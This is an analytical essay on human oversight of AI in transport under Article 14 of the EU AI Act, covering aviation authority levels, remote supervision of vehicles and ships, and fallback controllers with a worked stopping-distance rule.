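The main argument for leaving vehicles, trains and aircraft to sector law is that specialised authorities already approve them. If Article 14 applied directly to an aircraft, the manufacturer might have to justify the same control to an aviation authority and an AI authority, which could disagree. Using a literal stop function in flight would also be dangerous unless somebody had worked out what should happen next. Aviation regulators are better placed to work that out than an authority that also supervises hiring software and exam scoring.

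Lawmakers gave similar reasons in 2026. They considered the old definition of a safety component too unclear and feared it would cover systems whose risks did not justify the burden. For machinery, they pointed to possible overlaps between two sets of rules. These concerns are reasonable, but the recitals give no figures for how many products faced duplicate checks or what the checks cost. The European Parliament's research service provides firmer evidence of a practical constraint. As of October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI had been published, on quality management, and the others were still in development. A wider scope would have put more companies under requirements that still lack technical detail.

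The critical-entity limit has a similar advantage. It focuses regulators on networks whose failure would affect many people, and spares a village with one experimental signal the cost of full compliance. A government's list is also easier to apply than a general test of importance, although access to it is restricted.

### Gaps and the provider's stated purpose

Some safety-critical transport systems may fall outside both routes. The EU rail directive excludes metros, and Annex III names only road traffic, so an AI system that drives a metro train can fall outside the high-risk class unless another listed product law covers it. The marine equipment directive covers equipment on board ships, so it does not apply to an AI system on shore that helps harbour staff prevent collisions. National safety rules may still require strict supervision in both cases, but the AI Act would add no human oversight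 requirements, even though the risk could be greater than at many of the road junctions it covers.

The critical-entity limit leaves another gap in road traffic. A malfunction at a junction is just as dangerous to a cyclist in a city that has not been identified as a critical entity. The limit makes sense if the law aims to prevent large disruptions, which recital 55 mentions, but less sense if it aims to protect everyone a faulty safety component might injure. Article 14 refers to risks to health and safety and does not limit them by the deployer's importance.

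The other common objection is that coverage depends on the provider's stated purpose. A provider could call its product a "flow optimisation platform", leave safety out of its brochure, and argue that the product performs no safety function. Paragraph 1b answers much of this objection, because a product that adjusts signals can endanger people however the provider describes it. But this protection depends on a sound analysis of how the product could fail, and the provider usually does that analysis first. An authority that sees only the brochure would have trouble challenging the result.

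A road authority can close part of the gap by contract, whether or not the government has identified the authority as critical. It can require that the tunnel system meet Article 14 and that the supplier hand over its analysis of what happens when the system fails. These terms would give the authority a claim against the supplier, but they would not make the system high-risk, so the supplier still could not be fined under Article 99 for breaching Article 16.

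## The case for a human decision on every safety-relevant action

Article 14 lets a provider choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Some of the people who would oversee the AI want a stricter rule, under which AI may inform a safety-relevant decision but a person must make it. Two pilots' groups, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), have set out this view in detail.

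ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* (December 2025) says that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The crew must be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them. The pilot then chooses one or none, and starts any action. If any automation acts on the AI's output, the pilot must be able to override it. For air traffic controllers and maintenance staff, the associations ask for the ability to "audit, adjust, and challenge" the system's output. This is slightly looser than the requirement for pilots, but they add that a human should always have the final authority.

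The AI Act doesn't require a human decision on every safety-relevant action. Under Article 14, a person must be able to override or reverse an output, and can do so after the system has acted.

The pilots can cite existing law. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* (2025) describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport. It notes that international rules give the pilot in command final authority over the flight, and that EU rules let the pilot depart from procedures in an emergency. But a pilot can be in command without making every decision by hand, as when the autopilot is flying, so a rule requiring a human decision on every safety-relevant action needs a separate justification.

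### Reasons for the rule

The most practical reason is that no designer can foresee every situation. The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA warn that an AI system may stop giving answers at the edge of the conditions it can handle, or make up a solution without telling the crew. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to detect when a system receives data from outside its intended conditions, but notes that this can be much harder with camera images than with simple sensor readings. A camera-based system could therefore misread an unusual scene and give no warning.

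The associations also claim that AI lacks human creativity and intuition. This argument is weaker because it depends on AI's general capabilities, which change quickly. The case can be made without it, because a pilot who smells smoke or hears something odd in a colleague's voice has information that the system may lack altogether. That is a good reason to keep a capable person in the cockpit with the power to intervene, but less clearly a reason to make that person approve every ordinary action.

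The associations argue that as long as pilots and controllers are accountable for the outcome, they must have a matching degree of control. They also fear that if a pilot and an AI system shared decisions, nobody would know who was liable, and pilots might choose the action that best protected them from blame rather than the safest one. This is a fair point, though it would be somewhat weaker if the law moved responsibility to the airline or the provider.

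ECA adds that pilots risk losing hands-on skills as automation takes over routine work. Requiring a human decision helps prevent this only if the pilot has to think about it. Comparing two diversion airports, unlike tapping "accept", gives a pilot practice in judging weather and fuel. The argument is therefore as much about how the display is designed as about who makes the final decision.

Public trust is the least certain of the reasons. ECA says that passengers trust pilots, but they might be just as comfortable with a pilot who can intervene as with one who decides everything. In July 2026, money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reported that EASA was preparing a public survey to ask whether people accept AI that recommends or decides, and whether they think operators must be able to intervene at any moment. ECA and IFALPA object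 to treating trust in AI as a "branding exercise" and want professionals to trust a system only as far as its abilities justify.

### EASA's levels of authority

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the person keeps, and defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation.

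| Level | What the system does | Person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Sorting or predicting data for the crew |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot confirms or changes |
| 2A | Decides or acts, while a person can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
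| 2B | Takes some decisions fairly independently and shares tasks with the person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while a person can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited | One person supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None | Fully unsupervised operation |

The pilots' rule fits Level 1 and the part of Level 2A in which the pilot decides and the system carries out the decision, for example by configuring the aircraft for landing. The rest of Level 2A breaks the rule, because the system may decide by itself to continue a landing. EASA still describes the pilot's authority there as full, because the pilot can abort the landing at any time. A provider's promise that people keep "full authority" may therefore mean that they make the decision, or only that they can reverse it.

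EASA assigns each system the highest level it can reach, keeps that level fixed throughout operation, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. A provider therefore cannot obtain a lower level on the grounds that crews mostly use its product for advice.

In its 2024 guidance, EASA also said it would initially not accept machine learning in components that need the highest assurance levels, regardless of who makes the decision. Aviation generally reserves those levels for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The agency was more cautious here than the pilots, whose rule would allow AI to advise on anything.

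### The 2025 proposal and what followed

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents them as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes the human oversight requirement in Article 14. The proposed rules are therefore the main route by which that requirement could reach cockpits and control towers.

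EASA's proposal allows AI to do more than advise. It covers both Level 1 and Level 2, with guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas such as flight operations. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

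Meanwhile, EASA moved further from the pilots' position. On 3 June 2026 it released a draft third issue of its guidance, the first to cover Level 3 systems. EASA (2026) said these systems could allow operations in which the person is remote or not present. The draft, which was open for consultation until 12 August, is guidance rather than law, but it shows that the agency regards a human decision on every action as one of several possible arrangements.

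EASA also doubts that a human decision is enough to make a system safe. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask applicants whether the person's expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

### One pilot at the controls

An EASA research project tested a related claim, that advanced cockpit systems could make up for the absence of a second pilot. Aircraft manufacturers had proposed letting one pilot fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other slept. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines whether this would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

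The project team reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, carried out a large survey and ran two experiments in realistic flight simulators. They used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures. They also described how two pilots handle situations ranging from a radio call to a fire, then worked out what would change if one of them was asleep.

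In a simulated medical emergency, one pilot, flying alone, made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport. The pilots corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together using FORDEC, a standard method (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). Almost all participants in the experiment were concerned about the lack of cross-checking.

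A simulation study suggested that a colleague takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot has become incapacitated, and the sensors the researchers reviewed were less accurate than a colleague. A pilot's thinking can also remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. Crews dealt with an engine fire during a solo segment as well as they did in normal operations, but they found it hard to work as a crew again after breaking off the segment.

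Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. On its project page, EASA accepted this conclusion for current cockpit designs and said it would focus on new cockpit technology in two-pilot operations, where it could gather data before considering smaller crews.

This does not prove that solo cruise flight is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the supporting systems, and few pilots took part in the A320 experiment. AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* reports that Christian Scherer, then Airbus's new head of commercial aircraft, had called single-pilot airline flights "technologically feasible". The president of the American pilots' union called the plans for solo cruise flight "a gamble with safety".

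The study strongly supports having a second pilot, but gives less support to the rule that a human must decide, because it compared one pilot with two rather than human decisions with AI decisions. The pilot who chose the wrong airport was making the kind of decision that the rule reserves for humans, and a second person had to correct it. The researchers expect that an aircraft system could provide a similar check for some predictable tasks, but not in all the situations that matter.

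### How to build a decision aid

If a person has to make the decision, the display should help them make a good one. The simplest design gives one recommendation, which the operator can accept, reject or change. A single recommendation is quick to read, and EASA would generally place this design at Level 1B. The pilots' associations would probably object that a single answer comes too close to a fixed outcome.

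A second design shows several options, ranked or side by side. The cockpit aid FOR-DEC AI, which Ryan describes, follows this approach. It organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty, and its developer says the pilot remains the decision-maker.

The most demanding design gives the operator evidence for and against each option, including the operator's own plan. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) develops this idea for railways, air traffic and power grids. Its main example is GridOptions, a tool already in use in the control room of an electricity transmission company. GridOptions predicts which power lines may become overloaded up to 24 hours ahead and proposes a set of deliberately different plans. Operators can compare how each plan balances grid security against the complexity of the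 work.

GridOptions cannot yet assess an operator's own plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding this feature so that operators can test their assumptions. They also suggest an alert when the tool recommends an action for the first time, questions about whether a recommendation fits what the operator knows, and feedback on patterns in the operator's past decisions. These proposals still need testing, but they respond to the pilots' concern about skill because the operator has to think before agreeing.

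The same framework describes three ways to divide the work. In the first, AI informs or advises and a person carries out every action. In the second, both can decide and act. In the third, AI runs whole functions and the person coordinates them. GridOptions offers only the first. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider the other two once the tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. They see a human decision on every action as a sensible starting point, whereas the pilots' associations see it as a lasting principle.

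### A rail decision from alert to action

An invented example shows how the framework's steps could work in a railway control centre. A freight train breaks down just beyond a long tunnel on a double-track line. An intercity train will reach the last station before the tunnel in six minutes.

The AI system combines train positions with track data, predicts that the intercity train will have to stop inside the tunnel unless somebody acts, and alerts the controller. It shows two options: the train can wait in the tunnel, which causes the least delay if the freight train restarts soon, or use the other track, which would delay two oncoming trains by eight minutes each. The display gives the reasons for each forecast and the system's confidence in it.

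The driver of a crowded train has just told the controller that its air conditioning has failed. The system has no data on this. The controller rules out waiting in the tunnel and enters a third plan, to hold the train at the station. The system finds that this would keep the other track free, but that another train needs the same platform in nine minutes, so the controller decides to use the other track.

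The controller then requests the route. The interlocking, conventional safety equipment that prevents conflicting train movements, keeps the signal red until the other track is clear. Once the train is moving, the controller records why the first option was unsuitable so that the provider can consider adding data on faults aboard trains.

Here the controller and the system each caught something the other had missed. But the interlocking didn't need anyone's approval to hold the signal at red, and requiring approval would be foolish. The pilots' rule makes much more sense for a choice between plans than for a protective action like this.

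### Delay, workload and routine approval

Some hazards do not leave time for a human decision. Rutten and colleagues assume that aircraft approved for solo cruise flight would avoid collisions automatically, with the pilot only monitoring the manoeuvre. The pilots' rule, taken literally, would not let an AI system do this. ECA and IFALPA leave some room for automatic action, because they say that AI should have authority comparable to that of "any normal aircraft system", and some normal systems act by themselves. This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up the claim that a person must start every action.

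It often works better to make the decision earlier. GridOptions gives operators hours to choose, and planners who balance air traffic between sectors can review automated proposals up to seven days before a flight. Rutten and colleagues recommend preparing diversion plans before take-off. In each case a person can still make the important choice, without having to make it during an emergency.

Workload is harder to deal with. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that the amount of traffic controllers can monitor is the main limit on airspace capacity, and they cite a forecast of 2% annual traffic growth, which compounds to about 22% over ten years. If a controller has to make every decision, the service will need more controllers or fewer decisions per flight.

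One answer is a display that combines alarms from several systems and puts the most urgent tasks first. But the pilots also call for several options, with reasons and confidence levels, which means more to read for each decision. A controller can probably manage this for a diversion, but not for every small change of heading. The rule needs a fairly narrow definition of "safety-relevant" to be workable.

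The most serious objection is that people may start to approve recommendations without checking them. Experiments on automation bias have measured this tendency, and the pilots' associations themselves warn against "blind 'faith'" in AI and want professionals to learn to challenge its outputs. Leyli-abadi and colleagues reply that systems designed to give evidence for and against several options reduce both excessive trust and excessive distrust.

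These replies are convincing when the operator has enough time and information to form an independent view. If the operator has only a few seconds and a confirmation button, the approval adds little safety and may leave that person with the blame, which ECA already sees as a danger for pilots. ECA and IFALPA therefore also demand that it be possible to reconstruct what the system showed the operator at any given time. This is useful because investigators could then judge whether the operator was in a position to decide.

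## The case for supervision with the power to intervene

When a person has only a few seconds to approve an action, it may be safer to put a human on the loop, so that the system acts by itself and a trained person intervenes only in exceptional cases. In the tunnel, the system could close a lane without waiting for the controller.

The main advantage is speed, because a late closure could cause a collision, which is worse than the queue caused by a needless one. Controllers who don't have to confirm a hundred correct closures also have more time for the one that looks odd. A confirmation step is easier to justify for reopening a lane, because a wrong reopening can send cars towards a stationary lorry before the controller has seen the picture.

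### Whether Article 14 describes this arrangement

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the human oversight Article 14 requires is a form of human-on-the-loop control. They replace the loop metaphor with a causal test, which asks whether the system would still produce its output if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If it would, but the person could prevent or change the result, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop.

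This test distinguishes designs that look almost the same on a screen. Suppose the tunnel system proposes to reopen lane two. If it waits for the controller to press "confirm", the controller is a gate, even if they press it without looking. If it reopens the lane after 20 seconds unless the controller presses "cancel", the controller is a switch. When the controller has left the room, the lane stays closed in the first design but reopens in the second. A widely used scale of automation puts the two designs on neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, despite this difference.

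Baum and Laux also distinguish when a person can intervene. A controller who watches live can change the decision at hand, while an engineer who reads the logs every week can only influence later ones. A manager can set limits in advance, such as on the sensitivity of emergency braking, which is useful when the system acts too fast for anyone to correct it. Baum and Laux count all three people as on the loop. Under Article 14, however, a weekly log review would hardly be enough by itself for a tunnel system, because nobody could use it to stop the system during an incident.

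The wording of Article 14 gives Baum and Laux considerable support, because people can only "reverse" an output that has already been produced or "interrupt" a system that is already running. They add that a person who approves everything without real judgement is in the loop but provides no oversight. In their view, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene in a way that substantially reduces risk.

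On a contrary reading, a gate can be a form of oversight. Article 14 also covers systems that only make recommendations, and requires that the person be able to disregard them. If the tunnel system waits for confirmation, the controller disregards its proposal by not confirming it. The two-person rule for face matches in paragraph 5 is a clearer example, because it makes both people gates and appears in an article headed "Human oversight".

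Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is a gate, and that one person can be both a gate and an overseer. They describe their taxonomy as a general proposal rather than an explanation of the Act's terms. The most convincing reading is that Article 14 requires a power to correct the system, as far as appropriate and proportionate, and lets the provider add a gate. A confirmation button for reopening lanes would therefore not be enough if the system also closed lanes by itself and nobody could reverse a closure.

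Many controllers would have both roles. Baum and Laux warn that a person who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to judge it. They suggest that someone else review patterns across many decisions, and that the system flag when the controller's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

A supervisor's view of a situation can also come to match the system's output. In Baum and Laux's example, a warning system's predictions have shaped an intensive-care doctor's sense of which patients are in danger. In transport, a supervisor who sees only the system's labelled boxes for cars and pedestrians cannot notice a pedestrian the system failed to label. The display should therefore include the unprocessed camera picture.

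### Four conditions for effective oversight

Being on the loop is not enough to make a supervisor effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. By this account, a remote supervisor of ten driverless shuttle buses would need to meet all four.

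Causal power means that the supervisor can make a relevant difference. A stop button that does not work provides no such power, nor does an override that the system ignores by default. A supervisor who can cancel a manoeuvre only during a fraction of a second formally has the power but may be unable to use it. Causal power can also extend to a system's effects, so a supervisor who can send a technician or call the police has more of it than one who can only press buttons.

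For epistemic access, the supervisor needs to know what the bus is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to, but does not need perfect knowledge. A supervisor who can't see that the bus is on a level crossing might stop it there. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions interpreting a system's output but not understanding its input. This gap matters for remote supervision, because a dirty camera lens may be the only clue to why the bus has not reacted to a cyclist.

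Self-control means that the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles. If the work is so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming, the oversight is ineffective. Telling the supervisor to concentrate is unlikely to solve this. A deployer would do better to change the job, for example with more varied tasks and regular feedback, and to train staff to recognise errors deliberately introduced into the system.

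Finally, the supervisor must want to reduce risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A supervisor who is also responsible for punctuality may hesitate to stop a bus. Having to write a report after every override could discourage justified ones, although Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can also make people more attentive. They find little in the Act that directly corresponds to this condition. A deployer therefore has to look for conflicts of interest itself, including in its bonus scheme.

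All the conditions must be met, so excellent video does not make up for a broken stop button. In this account, causal power, knowledge and self-control also make a person morally responsible, so it would be wrong to blame a supervisor who never had a working way to stop the bus. The framework's main weakness is that it sets no thresholds. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions open because contexts differ. A deployer can use the conditions to decide what to test, but not to determine how many buses are too many for one supervisor.

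### How a person can intervene

Two recent sets of rules contain more technical detail than Article 14. In July 2025, Germany's transport ministry issued an ordinance on remote driving, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), published in the official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships, included in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).

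A **stop** needs the least information, since the supervisor only needs to know that something is wrong and that stopping will not make it worse. It must work quickly, because a bus at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in every second of delay. The German ordinance requires one emergency switch for the remote driver and another for the passengers. Either must bring the vehicle to a "minimal-risk state", in which it stands still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. A remote stop fails if the connection is down, so the vehicle must also detect a lost connection and stop by itself.

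With an **override**, the person replaces the system's action with another. This takes more knowledge than stopping, because the new action could also be wrong. Under the ships code, the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls and immediately effective. Without that independence, a software crash could disable both the system and the override. Two people might give conflicting commands, so the code allows control from only one place at a time and requires a clear indication of where that is.

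A **veto** gives the supervisor a limited time to cancel an action before the system carries it out. The supervisor needs to see the planned action, the reason for it and the time left. The connection has to deliver the warning early enough and return the answer before the deadline. If the tunnel system allows 20 seconds and the warning arrives five seconds late, the controller has at most 15 seconds to look, decide and press the button. The most serious weakness is that the system goes ahead if it gets no answer, whether the controller agrees, is on the phone or never received the warning.

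In a **takeover request**, the system asks a person to assume control. That person then has to understand a situation they may not have been following. The ships code calls for "ample time and sufficient information" but gives no number of seconds, which is reasonable for a code that covers both open sea and crowded harbours. The request can fail because nobody answers, or because somebody accepts control before understanding what is happening. The system therefore needs a safe state it can enter without an answer.

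In **remote assistance**, the vehicle keeps driving itself but asks for help with a particular decision. For example, a shuttle bus may be stuck behind a delivery van that it can pass only by crossing a solid line. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and sends the data needed to assess it, and a supervisor decides whether to clear it. The connection can be slower than for remote driving because the bus is waiting, but long delays hold up passengers and traffic. If the picture hides an oncoming motorcycle, the supervisor may approve a dangerous manoeuvre. The Act therefore requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people.

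Remote driving places the heaviest demands on the connection, because a person steers and brakes from a distance. The German ordinance requires a view at least 210 degrees wide for cars and vans, and sound from around the vehicle that the driver cannot switch off. It normally allows a total of 0.2 seconds for the picture to reach the screen and the driver's command to reach the vehicle's controls. At the maximum speed of 80 km/h, the vehicle travels 4.44 metres in that time, and it travels further while the driver reacts.

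If the delay grows, the driver has to slow down so that the vehicle covers no more ground during the delay than before:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ delay in seconds

When the connection delay is 0.25 seconds, the rule lowers the speed from 80 km/h to 64 km/h. This helps when the connection gets slower, but not when it fails completely. If it fails, the vehicle must reach the minimal-risk state without the driver. It must also have a separate emergency braking system.

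Only some of these methods are supervision in Baum and Laux's sense. A remote driver acts as a gate for nearly every movement of the vehicle. A person giving remote assistance acts as a gate for unusual manoeuvres, because the bus waits for their clearance, and as a switch for the rest of the journey. A company that advertises "remote supervision" may be offering any of these arrangements, so a city should ask what the person can do and what happens if they do nothing.

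### Metros, German roads and autonomous ships

Driverless metros are the oldest of the three models. Paris has run line 14 without drivers since it opened in 1998, and Copenhagen's metro has never had drivers. Automatic train protection keeps the trains apart and brakes them without human input. Staff in the control centre monitor the whole line, adjust the service, watch camera pictures, speak to passengers and send colleagues to a train that cannot continue. These metros are encouraging evidence for supervision by exception, but their conditions are unusually favourable. They mostly use conventional automation rather than AI, and they run on their own tracks, often behind platform doors, whereas a shuttle bus has to deal with cyclists and badly parked vans.

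In 2021, Germany created the role of technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) for autonomous vehicles in approved operating areas. According to Rödl's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, the supervisor may only clear or specify manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle, which plans and carries out all the driving itself. Amendments in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, made explicit that the supervisor must assess an alternative manoeuvre before clearing it. A separate ordinance, reproduced by Verkehrslexikon, sets requirements for the supervisor, the manufacturer and the vehicle's keeper (roughly the deployer).

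In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the digital industry association Bitkom calls the full inspection required of the keeper every 90 days disproportionate, because the vehicles constantly run checks on themselves. That is a fair argument for some components, but it is weaker for faults that the self-diagnosis might miss, which would also never produce an alert for the supervisor.

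Remote driving has much stricter rules about the driver. The remote driver legally counts as the vehicle's driver and may drive only one vehicle at a time. They must take a breath test before work, and the control station must continuously check that they are present and attentive. If they leave the seat, the vehicle goes into the minimal-risk state. If their attention lapses, they first get a warning. These checks are meant to ensure what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, though a camera can detect closed eyes more easily than inattention that has no visible signs.

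The two German roles can also work together. In its reasons for the draft ordinance notified to the European Commission, the ministry suggested that a remote driver could take over when an autonomous vehicle reaches the limit of its operating area. It also acknowledged that technological hurdles were preventing companies from using many of the options in the autonomous driving law. Each keeper must have independent researchers evaluate the effects of remote driving on traffic and on the drivers. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. These reports should provide better evidence than either set of rules does now.

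The ships code requires a human master to be responsible for each vessel at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators must be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate and override it. They should also "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without putting the task at risk. This standard would be hard to meet for somebody responsible for several ships, and almost impossible if two of them needed help at once.

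| Role | Powers | Qualifications | Main duties | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metro controller | Hold trains, change the service, send staff | Set by the metro company and national rules | Monitor the line, respond to faults, inform passengers | National law, as the EU rail directive excludes metros |
| German technical supervisor | Clear or specify manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle | Set by a separate ordinance | Assess manoeuvres, respond to the vehicle's signals, contact passengers after a safety stop | In the Road Traffic Act since 2021 |
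| German remote driver | Steer, brake, make an emergency stop | At least 21, three years with the relevant licence, special training, medical fitness | Drive one vehicle, observe driving and rest times | In force from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2030 |
| Ship's remote operator | Supervise, override, take over | At least the level in the international convention for seafarers, plus training in remote operation | Keep watch, stay ready to take over | Voluntary code since 1 July 2026 |

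According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), a mandatory version of the code for these ships should follow by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032. For now, governments can test the voluntary version.

These models are useful as examples of what a provider could build, but none shows how to comply with Article 14, which generally does not apply directly to metros, road vehicles or ships. The German remote-driving rules are the most precise about connections and attention, while the ships code is more useful on alerts and staffing.

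### One person and many vehicles

People who favour supervision argue that a supervisor does not need to watch every bus, because the vehicles drive themselves and the supervisor deals only with the few that signal for help. This is their reply to the usual objection that nobody can watch ten buses at once. A fleet in which each bus needs two minutes of assistance a day gives the supervisor far less work than one in which each bus needs constant attention.

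This makes alert quality critical. The ships code calls for no more than one alert per situation where practicable, and each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. A screen that covers several ships must sort alerts by ship and let the operator pass some to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship must count as an alarm.

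Software can also select which decisions a person needs to see. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which an AI system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it. If there are several, a person chooses. Researchers have found that this improves accuracy on certain tasks. However, the minimum probability is guaranteed only if new cases resemble those used to set up the method, and an unusual traffic situation may not resemble them.

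The ships code requires a minimum crewing document for each ship and a combined plan for a centre that operates several. Crew numbers must account for emergencies as well as normal operation, and adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a new review. The code sets no fixed number of ships per person, which is sensible because a ship in mid-ocean needs less attention than one entering a port, but this leaves much to the discretion of the authority that approves the plan.

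The reply is convincing for problems that the system detects. It does not work when a bus fails to detect a pedestrian and so sends no alert. The supervisor would then have to notice the error on one of ten screens, which requires the constant watching that alerts are supposed to make unnecessary. Baum and Laux acknowledge that supervision can be harder than taking part in each decision, because the person has to stay vigilant without being actively involved.

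Requests can also arrive together. If a mobile network fails, all ten buses may stop within seconds, and a remote driver can legally drive only one of them at a time once the connection returns. The deployer therefore needs enough staff for simultaneous stops as well as for the average hour. How many people it needs will depend largely on where the buses stop. The supervisor can deal with buses at the kerb one after another, but has to deal with a bus on a tram crossing immediately.

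## The case for systems that reach a safe state without human help

When a bus needs an answer, its remote supervisor may be helping another bus or may have lost the connection. Many safety engineers therefore want the vehicle to reach a safe state even if nobody responds. A supervisor who does respond can still improve the outcome, for example by sending a technician, but the provider may not rely on that response when arguing that the system is safe.

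Onboard software can start braking in a fraction of a second, without waiting for an operator who may be watching another screen. Because the software can act without human approval, the provider has to limit in advance what it may do.

### From operating limits to a restart

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* puts most of this design into law. It sets the technical rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles on a fixed route.

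The manufacturer first defines the vehicle's operating limits, or "operational design domain": the area, type of road, time of day, and rain, snow, fog and light in which it can drive. Safety is easier to test within narrow limits. A provider can gather decent evidence that a shuttle is safe on one four-kilometre route in daylight, but can hardly show that it is safe everywhere.

Monitoring software then checks many times a second whether the vehicle is within those limits and its parts are working. Under the regulation, the vehicle must recognise the limits, anticipate leaving them, diagnose its own faults and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. Anticipation is especially useful because a shuttle that detects fog ahead can wait at the next bus stop instead of halting in the fog.

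Detecting a departure depends on a threshold. A monitor that reacts to every brief anomaly will stop the shuttle several times a day, but one that waits for certainty may react too late. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amended the rules in March, addresses one version of this problem by allowing a car that is parking itself to continue if it only appeared to leave its permitted area, for example because of a brief positioning error.

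After a real departure, the monitor switches to a simpler controller, a design engineers often call a Simplex architecture. The AI may be able to plan a path around a delivery van, while the fallback controller only has to brake along a path already known to be clear. Because the fallback controller does so little, engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the AI, and can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

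Industrial standards give another reason for a simple fallback. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) examines IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest, and does not recommend AI at level 2 or above, because AI can make software harder to understand, predict and verify. With a conventional fallback, a provider can use AI for driving without relying on it when the driving fails.

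The fallback controller brings the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", the regulation's term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle may leave that state only after its self-checks, a person, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. Otherwise, a shuttle with a loose cable could stop and restart every few seconds.

### The switching rule

A runtime monitor needs an exact rule for when to switch. Let x be the state of the vehicle, including its position, speed and working sensors. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller can still reach a safe state. If the next check is T seconds away, the monitor leaves the AI in control only while

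x(t + T) ∈ R

holds for every state the vehicle could be in by then. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once. The monitor has to look one check ahead because switching is no use once the vehicle has left R.

For a shuttle on a straight road, the rule becomes a comparison of distances:

v·τ + v²/(2b) + m ≤ d

Here v is the speed in metres per second and τ is the longest delay before the brakes act, including the wait for the next check. The fallback controller brakes at b metres per second squared, and m is a safety margin. On the right, d is the distance ahead that the working sensors confirm is clear.

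Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a margin of 3 metres. Some passengers are standing, so the fallback controller brakes at 2.4 m/s², which is the regulation's general limit on acceleration for such vehicles outside emergencies. The shuttle needs

8.33 × 0.5 + 8.33² ÷ (2 × 2.4) + 3 ≈ 21.6 metres

A long-range laser scanner confirms that 60 metres are clear, so the AI stays in control. Then the scanner fails, and the cameras can confirm only 15 metres. The rule is no longer met, so the monitor switches control away from the AI.

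| Speed | Braking | Distance needed, including margin | Rule holds with 60 m clear? | Rule holds with 15 m clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.4 m/s² | 21.6 m | Yes | No |
| 30 km/h | 4.0 m/s² | 15.8 m | Yes | No |
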